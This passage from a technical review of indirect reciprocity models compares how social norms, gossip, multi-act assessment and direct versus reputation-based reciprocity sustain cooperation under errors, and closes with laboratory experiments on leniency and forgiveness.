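If observers approve of a good agent who helps a bad one, they agree about the donor even when they disagree about the recipient. This keeps cooperation high, but it also gives ALLC agents good labels for help that the norm's followers would not give. Consistent standing and L5 condemn such help, so they hold ALLC back over a wider range of benefits, but disagreement spreads further. Under these two norms, disagreement about a recipient still doesn't affect opinions of a bad donor who helps, because bad donors regain approval by helping anybody. Under stern judging and judging, bad donors don't regain approval by helping bad recipients, so disagreement spreads through them too. Defectors always invade stern judging, and they invade judging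 unless the benefit is at least 5 to 10 times the cost.

How a norm judges good agents who help bad ones also matters in other models. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, in which reputations and help can take any value between none and full, identifies this judgment as the key factor in how fast each of the leading eight norms recovers from a single disagreement. When observers in that model miss some acts, mainly the speed of convergence changes. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that work of this kind considers only rivals that differ slightly from the resident norm, so it doesn't test whether free-riders can invade a cooperative population directly.

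The evidence on whether any cooperative norm is stable is mixed. In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) analysed all possible rules in their own model of private assessment. They found many stable rules when nobody makes mistakes and none when people do. Whether simple standing is stable therefore depends on the stakes and on how a model represents errors and rivals.

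Cooperation can also survive when a norm loses to unconditional cooperators (ALLC). In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) simulated private monitoring and found that it made cooperation narrower and less stable, but that discriminators and ALLC could stably coexist.

### Harsh norms that survive noise

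Shunning can be stable under noise even though it is the least tolerant of the four familiar norms. This complicates the idea that noise favours forgiving norms, which simple standing's success and stern judging's failure suggest. At a 10% error rate, shunning is stable when the benefit is between 5.96 and 6.43 times the cost. Below that range, agents who consider everyone bad invade it, and above it image scorers do.

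Shunning survives but produces little cooperation. An observer approves of a donor only if the donor helped and the observer considers the recipient good, so the observer disapproves whenever the two disagree about the recipient. Shunners help one another 11% of the time, barely more often than they help a rare agent who considers everyone bad (10.9%). With a benefit of 6 and a cost of 1, they earn about 0.55 per round, compared with 5 under full cooperation. The stable range is widest when the error rate is around 10%. More accurate judgment narrows it, because shunners get their slight advantage from helping people they have mislabelled as good.

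Forgiveness alone does not make a norm stable. Every other norm can invade a population that approves of everyone, and image scoring, which never condemns help, is unstable whatever the benefit of help. Simple standing also relies on its one harsh judgment, which condemns refusing to help a good recipient. In the comparison of the leading eight, condemning help for bad recipients weakened cooperation but made it harder for ALLC to invade, so some harshness can make a norm more stable even under noise.

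All these models give everyone the same error rate. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* instead varies the rate across observers, from zero to one half, at which point a judgment is no better than a coin toss. Its simulations use populations of 100 that all follow one of the leading eight norms, to test who does worse by making more errors.

Carelessness reduces an agent's payoff most clearly under judging, one of the two norms that fail to sustain cooperation. By the paper's approximate formula, an observer who never errs ends up approving of nobody under judging, while one who forms opinions at random approves of half the population. Careless observers therefore help more than careful ones but receive hardly any more help. Under simple standing, an observer who never errs approves of about three quarters of the population, while a random one still approves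 of half. Careless agents therefore help less than careful ones, and the norm does not penalize them heavily.

The paper suggests that this penalty makes judging more robust to errors than any of the other seven norms. But the penalty falls on misplaced generosity in a population where careful players help almost nobody, and the simulations exclude competition from other norms or defectors. They also assume an average error rate of one in four, far above the rates at which simple standing and stern judging differ most.

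## Restoring agreement: gossip, shared records and judging from several actions

Stern judging fails under private assessment because its followers cannot resolve a disagreement about someone's reputation once it begins. Agents can overcome this by comparing opinions until they mostly agree, or by judging each person on several acts, so that no single disputed act decides a reputation.

### How much gossip is enough

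Many models assume that gossip spreads fast enough to make opinions public. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, worked out how much gossip that takes. In their model, every agent plays the donation game with every other agent. Each agent then judges every donor by one random act, so two observers usually judge the same donor by different acts. A period of gossip follows, then another round of private judgments, and so on until reputations settle.

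Gossip takes one of two forms. In the first, every agent in each round picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of a given person. This produces agreement even though nobody weighs evidence, because some opinions happen to be copied more than others until only one is left. After T rounds among N agents, the number of pairs who disagree about the person is multiplied by e^(−τ), where τ = T/N. In the second form, one agent is chosen at random as the source, and each of the others adopts the source's opinion of a given person with probability Q. A donor and an observer have both consulted the source with probability Q², so disagreement is multiplied by 1 − Q². The two forms are equivalent when e^(−τ) = 1 − Q².

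With gossip among peers, a group of 1,000 needs ten times as many rounds as a group of 100 to reach the same level of agreement, and in an infinite population no finite number of rounds would have any effect. If individuals instead consult a single source, a given chance of consulting it has the same effect in a group of any size.

With gossip, stern judges resist both ALLC and ALLD if the benefit exceeds the minimum that applies under public assessment and if

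τ > ln[(2 − β/(β − 1/(2(1 − e)))) × β/(β − β*)].

Here β is b/c, e and ε are the rates of assessment and execution errors as before, and β* is the public minimum, 1/[(1 − 2e)(1 − ε)]. With b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 2%, τ must exceed 0.12, which takes about 12 rounds of gossip among 100 agents or a one-in-three chance of consulting the source. The threshold rises with either error rate and falls as the benefit grows.

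This small amount of gossip is enough because it only has to raise approval among stern judges above 56%, the level at which they overtake defectors. High cooperation requires much more gossip. The table shows results from the model's equations for populations made up entirely of discriminators, with both error rates still at 2%.

| Gossip (τ) | Rounds among 100 agents | Equivalent chance of consulting the source | Good labels under stern judging | Good labels under simple standing |
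|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.12 | 12 | 33% | 56% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 57% | 70% | 91% |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 88% | 94% | 95% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Simple standing produces more good labels than stern judging at every finite level of gossip, yet it needs more gossip to be stable. Its weak point is again ALLC, whose reputation does not suffer from disagreement. Simple standing keeps ALLC out only if

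b/c < e^τ/[(1 − 2e)(1 − ε)r],

where r is the share of good labels. With a benefit of five times the cost, τ must be about 1.5, more than ten times what stern judging needs. With a benefit of 1.5 times the cost, 0.23 is enough. Losing to ALLC is less serious than losing to ALLD, since discriminators and ALLC agents can sometimes coexist, but gossip clearly does more for the stricter norm.

Agents can achieve the same effect without talking. If an observer judges a donor by the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of the observer's own, the disagreement is removed for that act. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that doing this with probability Q² is mathematically equivalent to consulting a source with probability Q. At the threshold in the example, observers need to take the donor's view in only one judgment out of nine.

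### How gossip fails

Real gossip contains errors. An agent may hear a good report and remember a bad one, or the reverse. With repeated retelling, the average opinion of any person drifts towards a value that depends only on the rates of these two errors, not on what the person did. In the gossip model, stern judges need longer gossip when these errors occur. Even with unlimited gossip, cooperation then requires a higher benefit than it would if opinions were fully public.

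Gossip biased towards good reports reduces the amount of gossip needed to keep defectors out under all the norms in the study. A bias towards bad reports always increases the amount needed under simple standing and shunning. Under stern judging with a lot of noise, a slight negative bias hurts, but a strong one helps and can even work better than faithful gossip. Stern judges approve of refusing to help a bad recipient, so they benefit from agreeing that somebody is bad even when they are wrong.

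These results assume that everyone gossips at the same rate and with the same bias, and that gossiping doesn't lower the speaker's payoff. They also leave out lying for gain, competing sources and groups that talk mainly among themselves, any of which could split a population into camps that disagree. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that gossip can explain cooperation only if it carries real information. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* notes that gossiping may also be risky, since the target may find out who spoke.

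### Why discriminators need correlated opinions

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe showed that the effect of gossip, public announcements and shared observation on stability depends only on how correlated opinions are. They describe a population by h, the chance that an agent considers a random other person good, and by the chance that a second agent also considers that person good, given that the first does. The second number equals h if opinions are independent and 1 under public assessment.

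When opinions are independent, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to help Ben while Cal watches. Her reputation with Cal depends on what Cal thinks of Ben, but she can't infer that from her own opinion of Ben, so she gains nothing by acting on it. If a good reputation is valuable enough, she does best to help everybody, and otherwise to help nobody. The one exception is generous scoring, which earns the same payoff as every alternative.

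A related argument covers rivals that have already become common. To Cal, a discriminator who helps 90% of recipients looks just like an agent who helps at random 90% of the time. The two earn the same, so residents cannot keep random helpers from drifting in. Murase and Hilbe argue that this also holds for norms with more than two labels or more complicated rules of judgment. The argument does not rule out stable mixtures of several strategies.

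If opinions are positively correlated, Ann's opinion helps predict Cal's, and discriminating can be beneficial. For the gossip model, this approach reproduces the threshold for stern judging when there are no execution errors, and extends the result from ALLC and ALLD to every other way of acting. It does not cover rivals who judge differently, and it leaves the cost of reaching agreement for later work.

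Agreement can also arise without any exchange of views. If 60% of all opinions are good and opinions are independent, two agents agree about a random person 52% of the time. They always agree if everyone approves of the same 60% of people and disapproves of the rest. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, simulated 171 strategies to see where populations end up between these extremes. They found that some norms lead to high agreement even though everyone judges privately. One way they do this is by approving of help regardless of who receives it, as image scoring and standing do. The extra agreement can raise or lower the amount of help.

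### Averaging opinions into one reputation

Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, studied another way of pooling opinions. In their model, opinions and help can take any value from 0 to 1, and agents regularly replace their private opinions of a person with the population's average. Averaging removes disagreements at once if everyone's opinion counts equally, and shrinks them by a constant factor each time if agents give extra weight to their own opinion.

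This does not make stern judging work. Suppose that errors have lowered everybody's reputation from 1 to 0.99, and everybody agrees about it. A donor then gives 0.99 of full help to a recipient with a reputation of 0.99. In the continuous version of stern judging, an observer gives the donor a reputation of 1 − x − z + 2xz, where x is the help given and z is the recipient's reputation. The result is 0.980, so the shortfall has doubled. It keeps growing, and after eight such rounds reputations are close to 0.5. Everybody still agrees, but on a middling reputation, which counts as a sign of misconduct under stern judging. Gossip in the previous model avoids this because agents pass on a verdict of either good or bad.

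Cooperation withstands errors only under the four leading-eight norms that approve of a good agent who helps a bad one. Under one of these norms, called staying, cooperation is only neutrally stable, so a small disturbance does not grow but may not disappear.

Averaging also weakens the incentive to judge well. Without it, an agent that judges slightly differently from its neighbours in a population following standing, simple standing or L4 earns less than they do whenever b > c, because it acts on its unusual opinions and others think less of it. With averaging, its opinions are absorbed into the common reputation, so it acts like everybody else and earns the same. Mun and colleagues conclude that slightly different rules of judgment can spread by chance. Agents who act differently still earn less, so the shared reputation stabilises behaviour without stabilising the rules used to judge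 it.

### Look twice, forgive once

Michel-Mata and colleagues keep opinions private but give observers more evidence. An observer samples M of a person's acts, judges each by the prevailing norm, and considers the person good if at least a share q of the acts pass. The ordinary discriminator has M = 1. With M = 2, a strict observer requires both acts to pass (q = 1), while a tolerant one requires only one (q = 1/2). They call the tolerant rule "look twice, forgive once".

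Take image scoring first, with a benefit of five times the cost and both error rates at 2%. If a share h of agents have a good label, a random act by a discriminator passes with probability

p = 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.98 × h.

With a single observation, h equals p, and the share of good labels is the 34% that results from the scoring dilemma. A strict observer who samples two actions approves with probability p², and the share falls to about 0.04%. The second observation doubles the chance of catching an isolated lapse, and each bad label leads to more refusals, which count as lapses too. Strict observers who sample more actions do even worse. A tolerant observer approves with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and the share rises to 99.8%. An agent loses its good label only if both sampled actions look bad, so a justified refusal seldom matters. Tolerant observers approve a defector only when they misjudge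 at least one of its actions, which happens about 4% of the time.

The same rule restores agreement among stern judges. Suppose their opinions of one another have become random, with half of all labels good. An observer then approves of half of a discriminator's acts. Three quarters of discriminators have at least one passing act out of two, so 75% of labels become good once everyone reassesses everyone. Donors and observers then agree about recipients more often, and further reassessments raise the share of good labels to about 85%, 92% and 97%, until it settles at 99.8%. Under strict assessment, the share settles at about 32% for discriminators, lower than the 45% for defectors.

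The resulting cooperation rate, over 99.8% under both norms, counts how often donors intend to help. Since one in fifty intended acts of help fails, about 97.8% of encounters end in help. A lone tolerant discriminator among defectors earns less than they do, so the strategy cannot spread from a single individual. According to the equations, in a population of only these two types, discriminators begin to spread once they make up about 11% under image scoring and about 47% under stern judging.

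"Stable" here means that neither ALLC nor ALLD can invade, but the margin against ALLC is narrow. Under image scoring, a tolerant discriminator earns about 3.913 per round and an ALLC agent about 3.912. In a population of 100, this difference would hardly slow the drift towards ALLC. Michel-Mata and colleagues' equations assume an infinite population, where there is no drift.

Agents who refuse to help at random are a more serious problem. If observers judge from two actions and overlook one lapse, an agent can occasionally refuse on purpose with little harm to its reputation. An agent that refuses 7% of recipients, whatever their reputation, earns about 3.93, more than the residents. Michel-Mata and colleagues confirm that such agents can invade a population in which everyone judges this way. A mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators can keep them out, and selection can lead to such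 a mixture when both kinds compete under image scoring or simple standing.

### How tolerant, and how well informed

Michel-Mata and colleagues also modeled agents that can choose how much to forgive. For each number of acts from two to six, they let strategies with every possible threshold compete with one another and with ALLC and ALLD. Either one threshold prevailed or two coexisted, and cooperation at these equilibria was between 99.2% and 99.9%.

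Selection favoured more forgiveness when errors were more frequent or the benefit of help was larger relative to its cost. Suppose observers use image scoring, look at two actions and forgive one refusal. An ALLC agent then has a slightly better reputation than a discriminator because it never refuses anyone, and this advantage grows with the error rate and the benefit of help. ALLC can invade once the benefit exceeds about 26 times the cost if both error rates are 1%, 13 times if they are 2%, and 6 times if they are 5%. Beyond these limits, discriminators need a more forgiving rule to match ALLC's reputation. When errors are rare and the benefit is small relative to the cost, selection favours stricter agents, because they save the cost of helping by refusing more often and lose little reputation.

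This supports the idea that better information favours harsher judgment, but only as a matter of degree. The errors in this model include accidental refusals, which more accurate observation does not prevent. The most unforgiving rule, which requires every act to pass, also does worse against ALLC and ALLD than judging from a single observation, for any M above one. The result concerns how much evidence an observer needs before condemning a person, not whether observers should condemn help for bad recipients, as stern judges do.

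Selection also does not favour using all the available evidence, even though observation is free in the model. With the tolerance threshold fixed, populations usually evolved to use the smallest available number of observations above one. Agents who sample four acts and require two good ones judge one another very accurately and consider only about 0.02% of people bad. A newcomer who samples two acts and requires one good one considers about 0.16% bad, so it helps less often and keeps more of its payoff. The residents sample four of its acts and overlook up to two bad ones, so they rarely judge it bad, and it earns about 0.001 more per round than they do. Larger samples survived only when errors were very frequent or the benefit of help was high.

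Michel-Mata and colleagues also let agents evolve both how many acts they looked at and how many bad ones they forgave, in populations where some agents looked at two acts and others at four, six or eight. Agents who looked twice and forgave once usually ended up alongside stricter agents who looked at more acts and could not resist ALLC and ALLD on their own. Tolerance also helped when agents disagreed over norms. When some judged by image scoring and others by stern judging, cooperation at the equilibria made up of discriminators still exceeded 97.5%, because under both norms helping a good person counts as good and refusing one counts as bad.

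### Graded scores and simple records

An observer who cannot look up several past acts can keep a running score instead. On a three-level scale of −1, 0 and 1, each act that passes raises the score by one, each that fails lowers it by one, and anyone at 0 or above counts as good. A cooperator whose acts pass 98% of the time is in bad standing about once in 2,450 times. Someone whose acts pass 2% of the time, such as a defector under image scoring, counts as good 2% of the time. Checking two past acts and forgiving one failure misjudges the cooperator about as rarely but counts the defector as good twice as often.

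In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid and colleagues (2023) applied such scores to the leading eight norms under private and unreliable information. A single disputed act usually changes the score an observer gives someone but not how the observer treats them, so a disagreement tends to die out before it spreads. They found that the scores correct errors in this way and that four of the eight norms are robust to these conditions. Players who help at random, at a rate matching the residents' cooperation rate, can still drift in if opinions are independent, because Murase and Hilbe's argument does not depend on the number of labels.

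An even simpler record counts only a person's own refusals, not whom they refused. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, asked when such a record can sustain cooperation if every agent must strictly prefer to follow the norm in each encounter. A refusal damages the record equally whoever the partner is, so for agents to help good partners and refuse bad ones, a clean record must be worth more than what an agent gains by refusing a partner who helps, and less than what it saves by refusing a partner who refuses. In the donation game both amounts equal c, so no simple record can sustain cooperation under this requirement.

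It can work in games where helping a partner who refuses leads to an especially large loss, as in a joint task that fails unless both contribute. Set the payoff from mutual help to 1 and from mutual refusal to 0. Let g be the extra gain from refusing a partner who helps, and l the loss from helping a partner who refuses. In Clark and colleagues' tolerant trigger strategies, two agents help each other if both have fewer than a fixed number of refusals on record. Justified refusals also count, so agents gradually reach the limit by meeting others who have already reached it.

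Suppose that lives are long, errors are rare and a share m of agents are in good standing. An agent in good standing earns m per encounter and uses up one refusal about every 1/(1 − m) encounters, so its last refusal is worth m/(1 − m). That must be less than l, or the agent would rather help a bad partner than use it. A newcomer values its first refusal less, because only a share 1 − m of agents live long enough to exhaust the allowance. The first refusal is therefore worth m, which must exceed g. Together the two conditions give

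g < m < l/(1 + l).

In the running example, g is 1/4, because refusing a helper earns 5 instead of 4. In the donation game l is also 1/4, and the upper limit on the share of agents in good standing, 0.2, is below the lower limit. Cooperation is therefore possible only if l exceeds 1/3. If helping a refuser left an agent with −4 instead of −1, l would be 1, and up to half of the population could be in good standing. Two agents would then help each other in at most a quarter of encounters. For 80% to be in good standing, the payoff from helping a refuser would have to be −16.

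This requirement also explains why image scorers who observe two of a partner's past actions and forgive one defection are vulnerable in the donation game. They keep out ALLC and ALLD, but their records don't distinguish refusing to help a defector from refusing to help a cooperator. An agent who refuses a few people at random therefore does just as well as one who refuses only defectors.

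## Own experience or reputation: which information selection favours

Tit-for-tat players know only how a partner has treated them, while discriminators go by how the partner has treated others. Most people have both kinds of information, and the two can conflict, as when a colleague who has always helped Ann has a poor reputation with everyone else. Schmid, Chatterjee, Hilbe and Nowak (2021) combined direct and indirect reciprocity in one model, in which players can choose which kind of information to use. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) extended the model beyond the donation game, and *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) added generalized reciprocity.

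### One strategy for both kinds of information

In each round of the 2021 model, two random members of a population of N meet, and each decides whether to help the other. Everyone else watches, and each onlooker independently misreads each player's act with probability e. Players never misread what happens in their own encounters. Once a pair has met, it will meet again with probability w.

Every player considers each of the others good or bad, and helps those it considers good. Four probabilities make up its strategy:

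- y is the chance that it considers a stranger good.
- p is the chance that it considers people good after they help.
- q is the chance that it considers them good after they refuse, so it measures forgiveness.
- λ is the chance that it takes account of an encounter it only watched.

At λ = 0, the player relies only on its own experience. At λ = 1, it responds to another player's latest act, no matter who received it. Tit for tat and image scoring are therefore the same strategy (y = p = 1, q = 0) applied to different information.

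Opinions are private, but because players judge only the act, disagreement does not spread as it does among stern judges.

### How much forgiveness each kind of information allows

Suppose that everybody trusts strangers, always approves of help and forgives refusals with probability q. If players use only their own experience, Ann benefits from helping Ben only if the two meet again. The limit on q is therefore the same as for generous tit for tat, 1 − c/(wb).

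When players count everything they see, Ann's act also changes the opinions of N − 2 onlookers. These opinions last only until her next encounter with anybody, when a new act replaces the old one. The chance W that she has another encounter is higher than w:

W = (N − 1)w / [1 + (N − 2)w].

Ben knows what Ann did, but onlookers sometimes misread it, so their opinions respond only 1 − 2e times as strongly. Averaged over everyone she might meet next, the response is weakened by the factor

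A = [1 + (N − 2)(1 − 2e)] / (N − 1).

The limit on forgiveness becomes 1 − c/(WAb), and generous scoring is the strategy that forgives exactly this much. In a large population whose members have many encounters, this limit approaches 1 − c/[(1 − 2e)b], the value found under public assessment.

Reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if the limit is above zero. Players who rely on their own experience need w > c/b, where w is Ann's chance of seeing Ben again. Players who rely on reputation need WA > c/b, where WA is Ann's chance of meeting anybody at all, discounted for misreading.

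At their limits, both strategies are equalizers, which can sustain cooperation but, as Hübner and colleagues note, are not evolutionarily stable. If onlookers misread acts, generous scoring has to be exactly at its limit. Players who forgive less refuse people when they would do better by helping everybody, and players who forgive more let defectors invade.

### Two worked cases

Take 50 players, a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Suppose first that the same pair seldom meets again (w = 0.1) but onlookers misread only 1% of acts. After any encounter, Ann can expect about 0.1 further meetings with Ben and 5.4 further encounters in all. If players go by their own experience, helping Ben brings back at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, less than the cost of 1, even if he never forgives a refusal. If they go by reputation, W is 0.845 and A is 0.980, so helping can bring back up to 4.1. Cooperation is therefore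 an equilibrium only through indirect reciprocity, and players can forgive 76% of refusals.

Suppose the pair can expect 19 further meetings (w = 0.95), but onlookers misread 42% of acts, which makes their reports little better than a coin toss. Helping Ben can return up to 4.75 to Ann through their later meetings, so generous tit for tat works with up to 79% forgiveness. Because her reputation hardly depends on what she does, A falls to 0.177 and helping returns less than 0.9 through reputation. Only direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation in this case.

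The table adds the cases in between. Its last two columns show the largest share of refusals that players can forgive.

| Chance of meeting again | Acts that onlookers misread | Own experience only | Everything seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | no cooperation | 76% |
| 0.1 | 42% | no cooperation | no cooperation |
| 0.95 | 1% | 79% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 79% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 42% | 79% | no cooperation |

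At these stakes, reputation can work even with very inaccurate reports, since generous scoring survives error rates of up to about 41%. If the benefit is only 1.5 times the cost, generous scoring fails at about 17%. More accurate reports also leave room for more forgiveness, because a refusal that everyone sees correctly already harms the offender more.

Pal and colleagues give a simple condition for reputation to allow more forgiveness than own experience:

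w < 1 − 2e.

Combining the two sources does not extend the range of cooperation. For any λ, the largest safe q is

1 − {[1 + (N − 2)wλ] / [1 + (N − 2)(1 − 2e)λ]} × c/(wb).

As λ rises, the fraction in braces either steadily falls or steadily rises, depending on whether w is below 1 − 2e, so one of the two extremes of λ always allows at least as much forgiveness as any mixture.

Own experience has an advantage only under the assumption that players never misread it. If they misread their own encounters as often as other people's, generous tit for tat needs w(1 − 2e) > c/b and generous scoring needs W(1 − 2e) > c/b. Ann is at least as likely to have another encounter with anybody as with Ben, so W ≥ w, and generous scoring works wherever generous tit for tat does.

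### Beyond the donation game

In the donation game, the benefit of being helped is the same whether or not one helps in return. Most social dilemmas lack this property. In a joint project, for example, a second contribution may be worth more or less than the first. Hübner and colleagues asked whether reciprocity can still sustain cooperation in any two-player game where both players do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, each does better when the other cooperates, and a lone refuser does better than a lone cooperator.

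They found that rules based only on a person's last act no longer work once players use outside information and make errors. The only equilibria among such rules are then ones where players ignore what others did, for example by always defecting. Their proof constructs a deviant who cooperates as often as everybody else but shifts some of that cooperation from one situation to another. This shift doesn't affect the deviant's payoff in the donation game, but in other games the payoff depends on the combination of both players' acts, and at least one version of the deviant earns more. Even a small change to the donation game's payoffs is enough to stop generous scoring from being an equilibrium.

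Cooperation returns if players also consider what the other person in the encounter did. This requires memory-one strategies, which players here can also apply to encounters they only watched. Hübner and colleagues prove that such strategies can sustain full cooperation in all of these games, for any λ, if pairs are likely enough to meet again and errors are rare enough.

Without errors, the required w can be calculated from the four payoffs. When both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they refuse, while a lone refuser earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0, players who use their own experience need w above 0.5. In a population of 50, players who use everything they see need only 0.02. The thresholds are the same in a hawk-dove game (the family that includes the snowdrift game) where players earn 2 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual refusal, while a lone refuser earns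 4 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Stag hunts need no reciprocity, because cooperating is already the best reply to cooperation.

The strategies differ between games. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, one strategy that works always cooperates with people who cooperated last time. It cooperates about 33% of the time with somebody who refused a cooperator, and 67% of the time with somebody who refused a refuser. This is a milder version of excusing justified refusals, although it depends on what the refused person did in that encounter, not on their reputation. In the hawk-dove game, the corresponding strategy always cooperates with people whose last encounter was mutual cooperation or mutual refusal. It cooperates only half the time with anyone who refused a cooperator or cooperated with a refuser. Penalising people who help refusers, as stern judging does, is therefore useful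 in the hawk-dove game but unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the donation game, the extra information does not lower the threshold at all. Equalizers that use it exist only where simpler ones do.

### Why reputation is harder to start

Generous scoring may fail to evolve even when it is an equilibrium, because ALLD is also an equilibrium. In the 2021 simulations, 50 players could choose between using only their own experience (λ = 0) and using all information (λ = 1). The simulations used b = 5 and c = 1, and new strategies appeared rarely.

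| Chance of meeting again | Acts that onlookers misread | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | Mostly defection |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | Cooperation, mainly through reputation |
| 0.999 | 1% | Cooperation, mainly through own experience |

At w = 0.3, generous scoring could have sustained cooperation while forgiving 74% of refusals, but populations rarely evolved this strategy. At w = 0.999, the limit on forgiveness differs by less than half a percentage point between own experience and reputation, which is too little to explain why selection favoured own experience.

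Direct reciprocity has an advantage over reputation when reciprocators are rare. Suppose a tenth of a very large population are reciprocators who forgive one refusal in ten, the rest are defectors, relationships are long and errors are almost absent. If the reciprocators use their own experience, they always help one another and earn 0.31 per round, against 0.05 for defectors. If they use reputation, every refusal of a defector damages their standing with other reciprocators, who then consider them good only a fifth of the time. They earn −0.01, less than the defectors. Reciprocators start to earn more than defectors when they make up about 3% of the population with own experience and about 22% with reputation.

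This is the scoring dilemma, and it makes the payoff from indirect reciprocity rise more than proportionally with the number of followers. *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity*, a post about the 2021 model, infers that a social norm has a noticeable effect only if enough people adopt it, and leaves open whether this holds for every norm. A norm that excuses justified refusals might need fewer followers if observers agree about which refusals were justified.

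Cooperation through reputation also declined quickly when more than about one player in the population tried a random strategy per generation, because no large majority could form. Cooperation through own experience was largely unaffected.

### Passing help on to somebody else

People who have just been helped sometimes help the next person they meet, whatever that person has done. Biologists call this generalised reciprocity. Pal and colleagues add it to the model with a fifth parameter, γ, the chance that a player lets what one partner did affect its opinion of everybody else.

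Pure generalised reciprocity can sustain full cooperation if w > c/b, as direct reciprocity can, but it allows much less forgiveness. The limit is

q ≤ (wb − c) / [wb + (N − 2)wc].

With w = 0.95 and the usual stakes, that is about 30% in a group of 10, 7% in a group of 50 and 0.4% in a group of 1,000. A helper benefits only if others pass the help on until it returns to the helper, and every forgiven refusal weakens the link between what the helper did and what it receives.

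When every player had to use the same kind of reciprocity, generalised reciprocity led mostly to defection, in both long and short relationships. More surprisingly, it also reduced cooperation when players could choose among all three kinds. In one case with w = 0.999 and onlookers misreading one act in a thousand, players used direct reciprocity 38% of the time, indirect 32% and generalised 30%. When generalised reciprocity was not an option, cooperation through direct reciprocity was abundant.

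Direct reciprocity starts to decline while everybody cooperates. Players then earn the same payoff regardless of whose past conduct they respond to, so those who pass help on can replace direct reciprocators by chance. These players appear just as cooperative but resist defectors poorly, and once defection has spread, populations rarely return to any kind of reciprocal cooperation. Unconditional cooperators undermine tit for tat in the same way, but in this case the trait that drifts is which information players use.

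Regular experimentation prevents this by keeping defectors around, so the strategies continue to earn different payoffs. When players chose a strategy at random in about one update in ten, populations mostly cooperated through direct reciprocity. With much less or much more experimentation, players used the three kinds of strategy about equally and cooperated only about half the time. Populations of cooperative direct reciprocators also took the longest to displace, and were usually replaced by others of the same kind.

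These simulations provide little evidence on whether generalised reciprocity benefits people in small or clustered groups, because all players meet at random. Pal and colleagues suggest that people may pass help on for reasons other than material payoff.

### When better reports would replace one's own history

The condition w < 1 − 2e means that a player expects fewer than 1/(2e) − 1 further meetings with a partner. Such a player can forgive more by relying on reputation, while one who expects more meetings does better with its own experience.

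| Acts that onlookers misread | Further meetings at which the two are equal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 1% | 49 |
| 0.1% | 499 |

Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of relationship over which reputation has the advantage. But the advantage is tiny near the boundary, and at high stakes both sources sustain cooperation on either side of it. More accurate reports matter most among people who will rarely meet again, because their own experience cannot sustain cooperation.

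Among regular partners, the simulations favour own experience more than the table does. In Pal and colleagues' simulations with a moderate rate of experimentation, onlookers made no mistakes, so the formula favours reputation in a relationship of any length. Players nevertheless relied mainly on direct reciprocity when they could expect about a thousand further meetings. In the 2021 simulations, accurate reports displaced own experience when partners expected about nine further meetings and few players were experimenting.

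For selection to favour reputation, onlookers must also see enough encounters. In a population of 50, a person has about 48 encounters with others between two meetings with the same partner. An onlooker who notices only 1% of these sees about one for every two meetings with that person, and mostly acts on their own experience whatever their λ. When the 2021 simulations cut observation to this level, the conditions that favoured reputation disappeared.

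These results apply to players who judge the act alone. The 2021 study also tested the leading eight norms, with onlookers misreading 5% of acts. If players gave any weight to other people's encounters, either ALLC or ALLD could invade each of the eight. If they used only their own experience, which they never misread, all eight resisted both.

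## What people do when information changes: the experiments

The models predict which rules copying and selection would favour, given what agents can see. Experimenters can test some of these predictions by paying people to play the donation game and varying what players learn about one another. If the models describe people well, mistakes should make regular partners more forgiving. Strangers should help more when others can see them, and should excuse those who refuse to help the undeserving.

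### Mistakes between regular partners

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated games with anonymous partners at a Harvard laboratory. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted about eight rounds on average, after which players changed partners. Helping cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In most sessions the computer reversed one move in eight. Players saw the resulting moves and learned when the computer had reversed their own, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

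The models use a single probability of forgiving a refusal, but Fudenberg and colleagues separately measured leniency, which means continuing to help after the partner's first refusal, and forgiveness, which means helping again after retaliating. The table covers the last four games of each session.

| Benefit divided by cost | Moves reversed | Cooperation overall | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
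| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |

As the models predict, people were more tolerant when a refusal might be an accident, and many explained afterwards that they had assumed the first refusal was accidental. Doubling the error rate did not increase tolerance further. If anything, people became slightly less lenient and less forgiving, but the drop in leniency was only marginally significant and the drop in forgiveness was not significant.

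Cooperation also depended on the ratio of benefit to cost. It fell to 32% at a ratio of 1.5, where always refusing was the only equilibrium. For a player who forgives every refusal with the same probability, the earlier limits combine to a maximum forgiveness probability of 1 − c/[(1 − 2ε)wb]. With these error and continuation rates, such a player cannot sustain cooperation at a ratio of 1.5, and can forgive at most 24% of refusals at a ratio of 2, 39% at 2.5 and 62% at 4.

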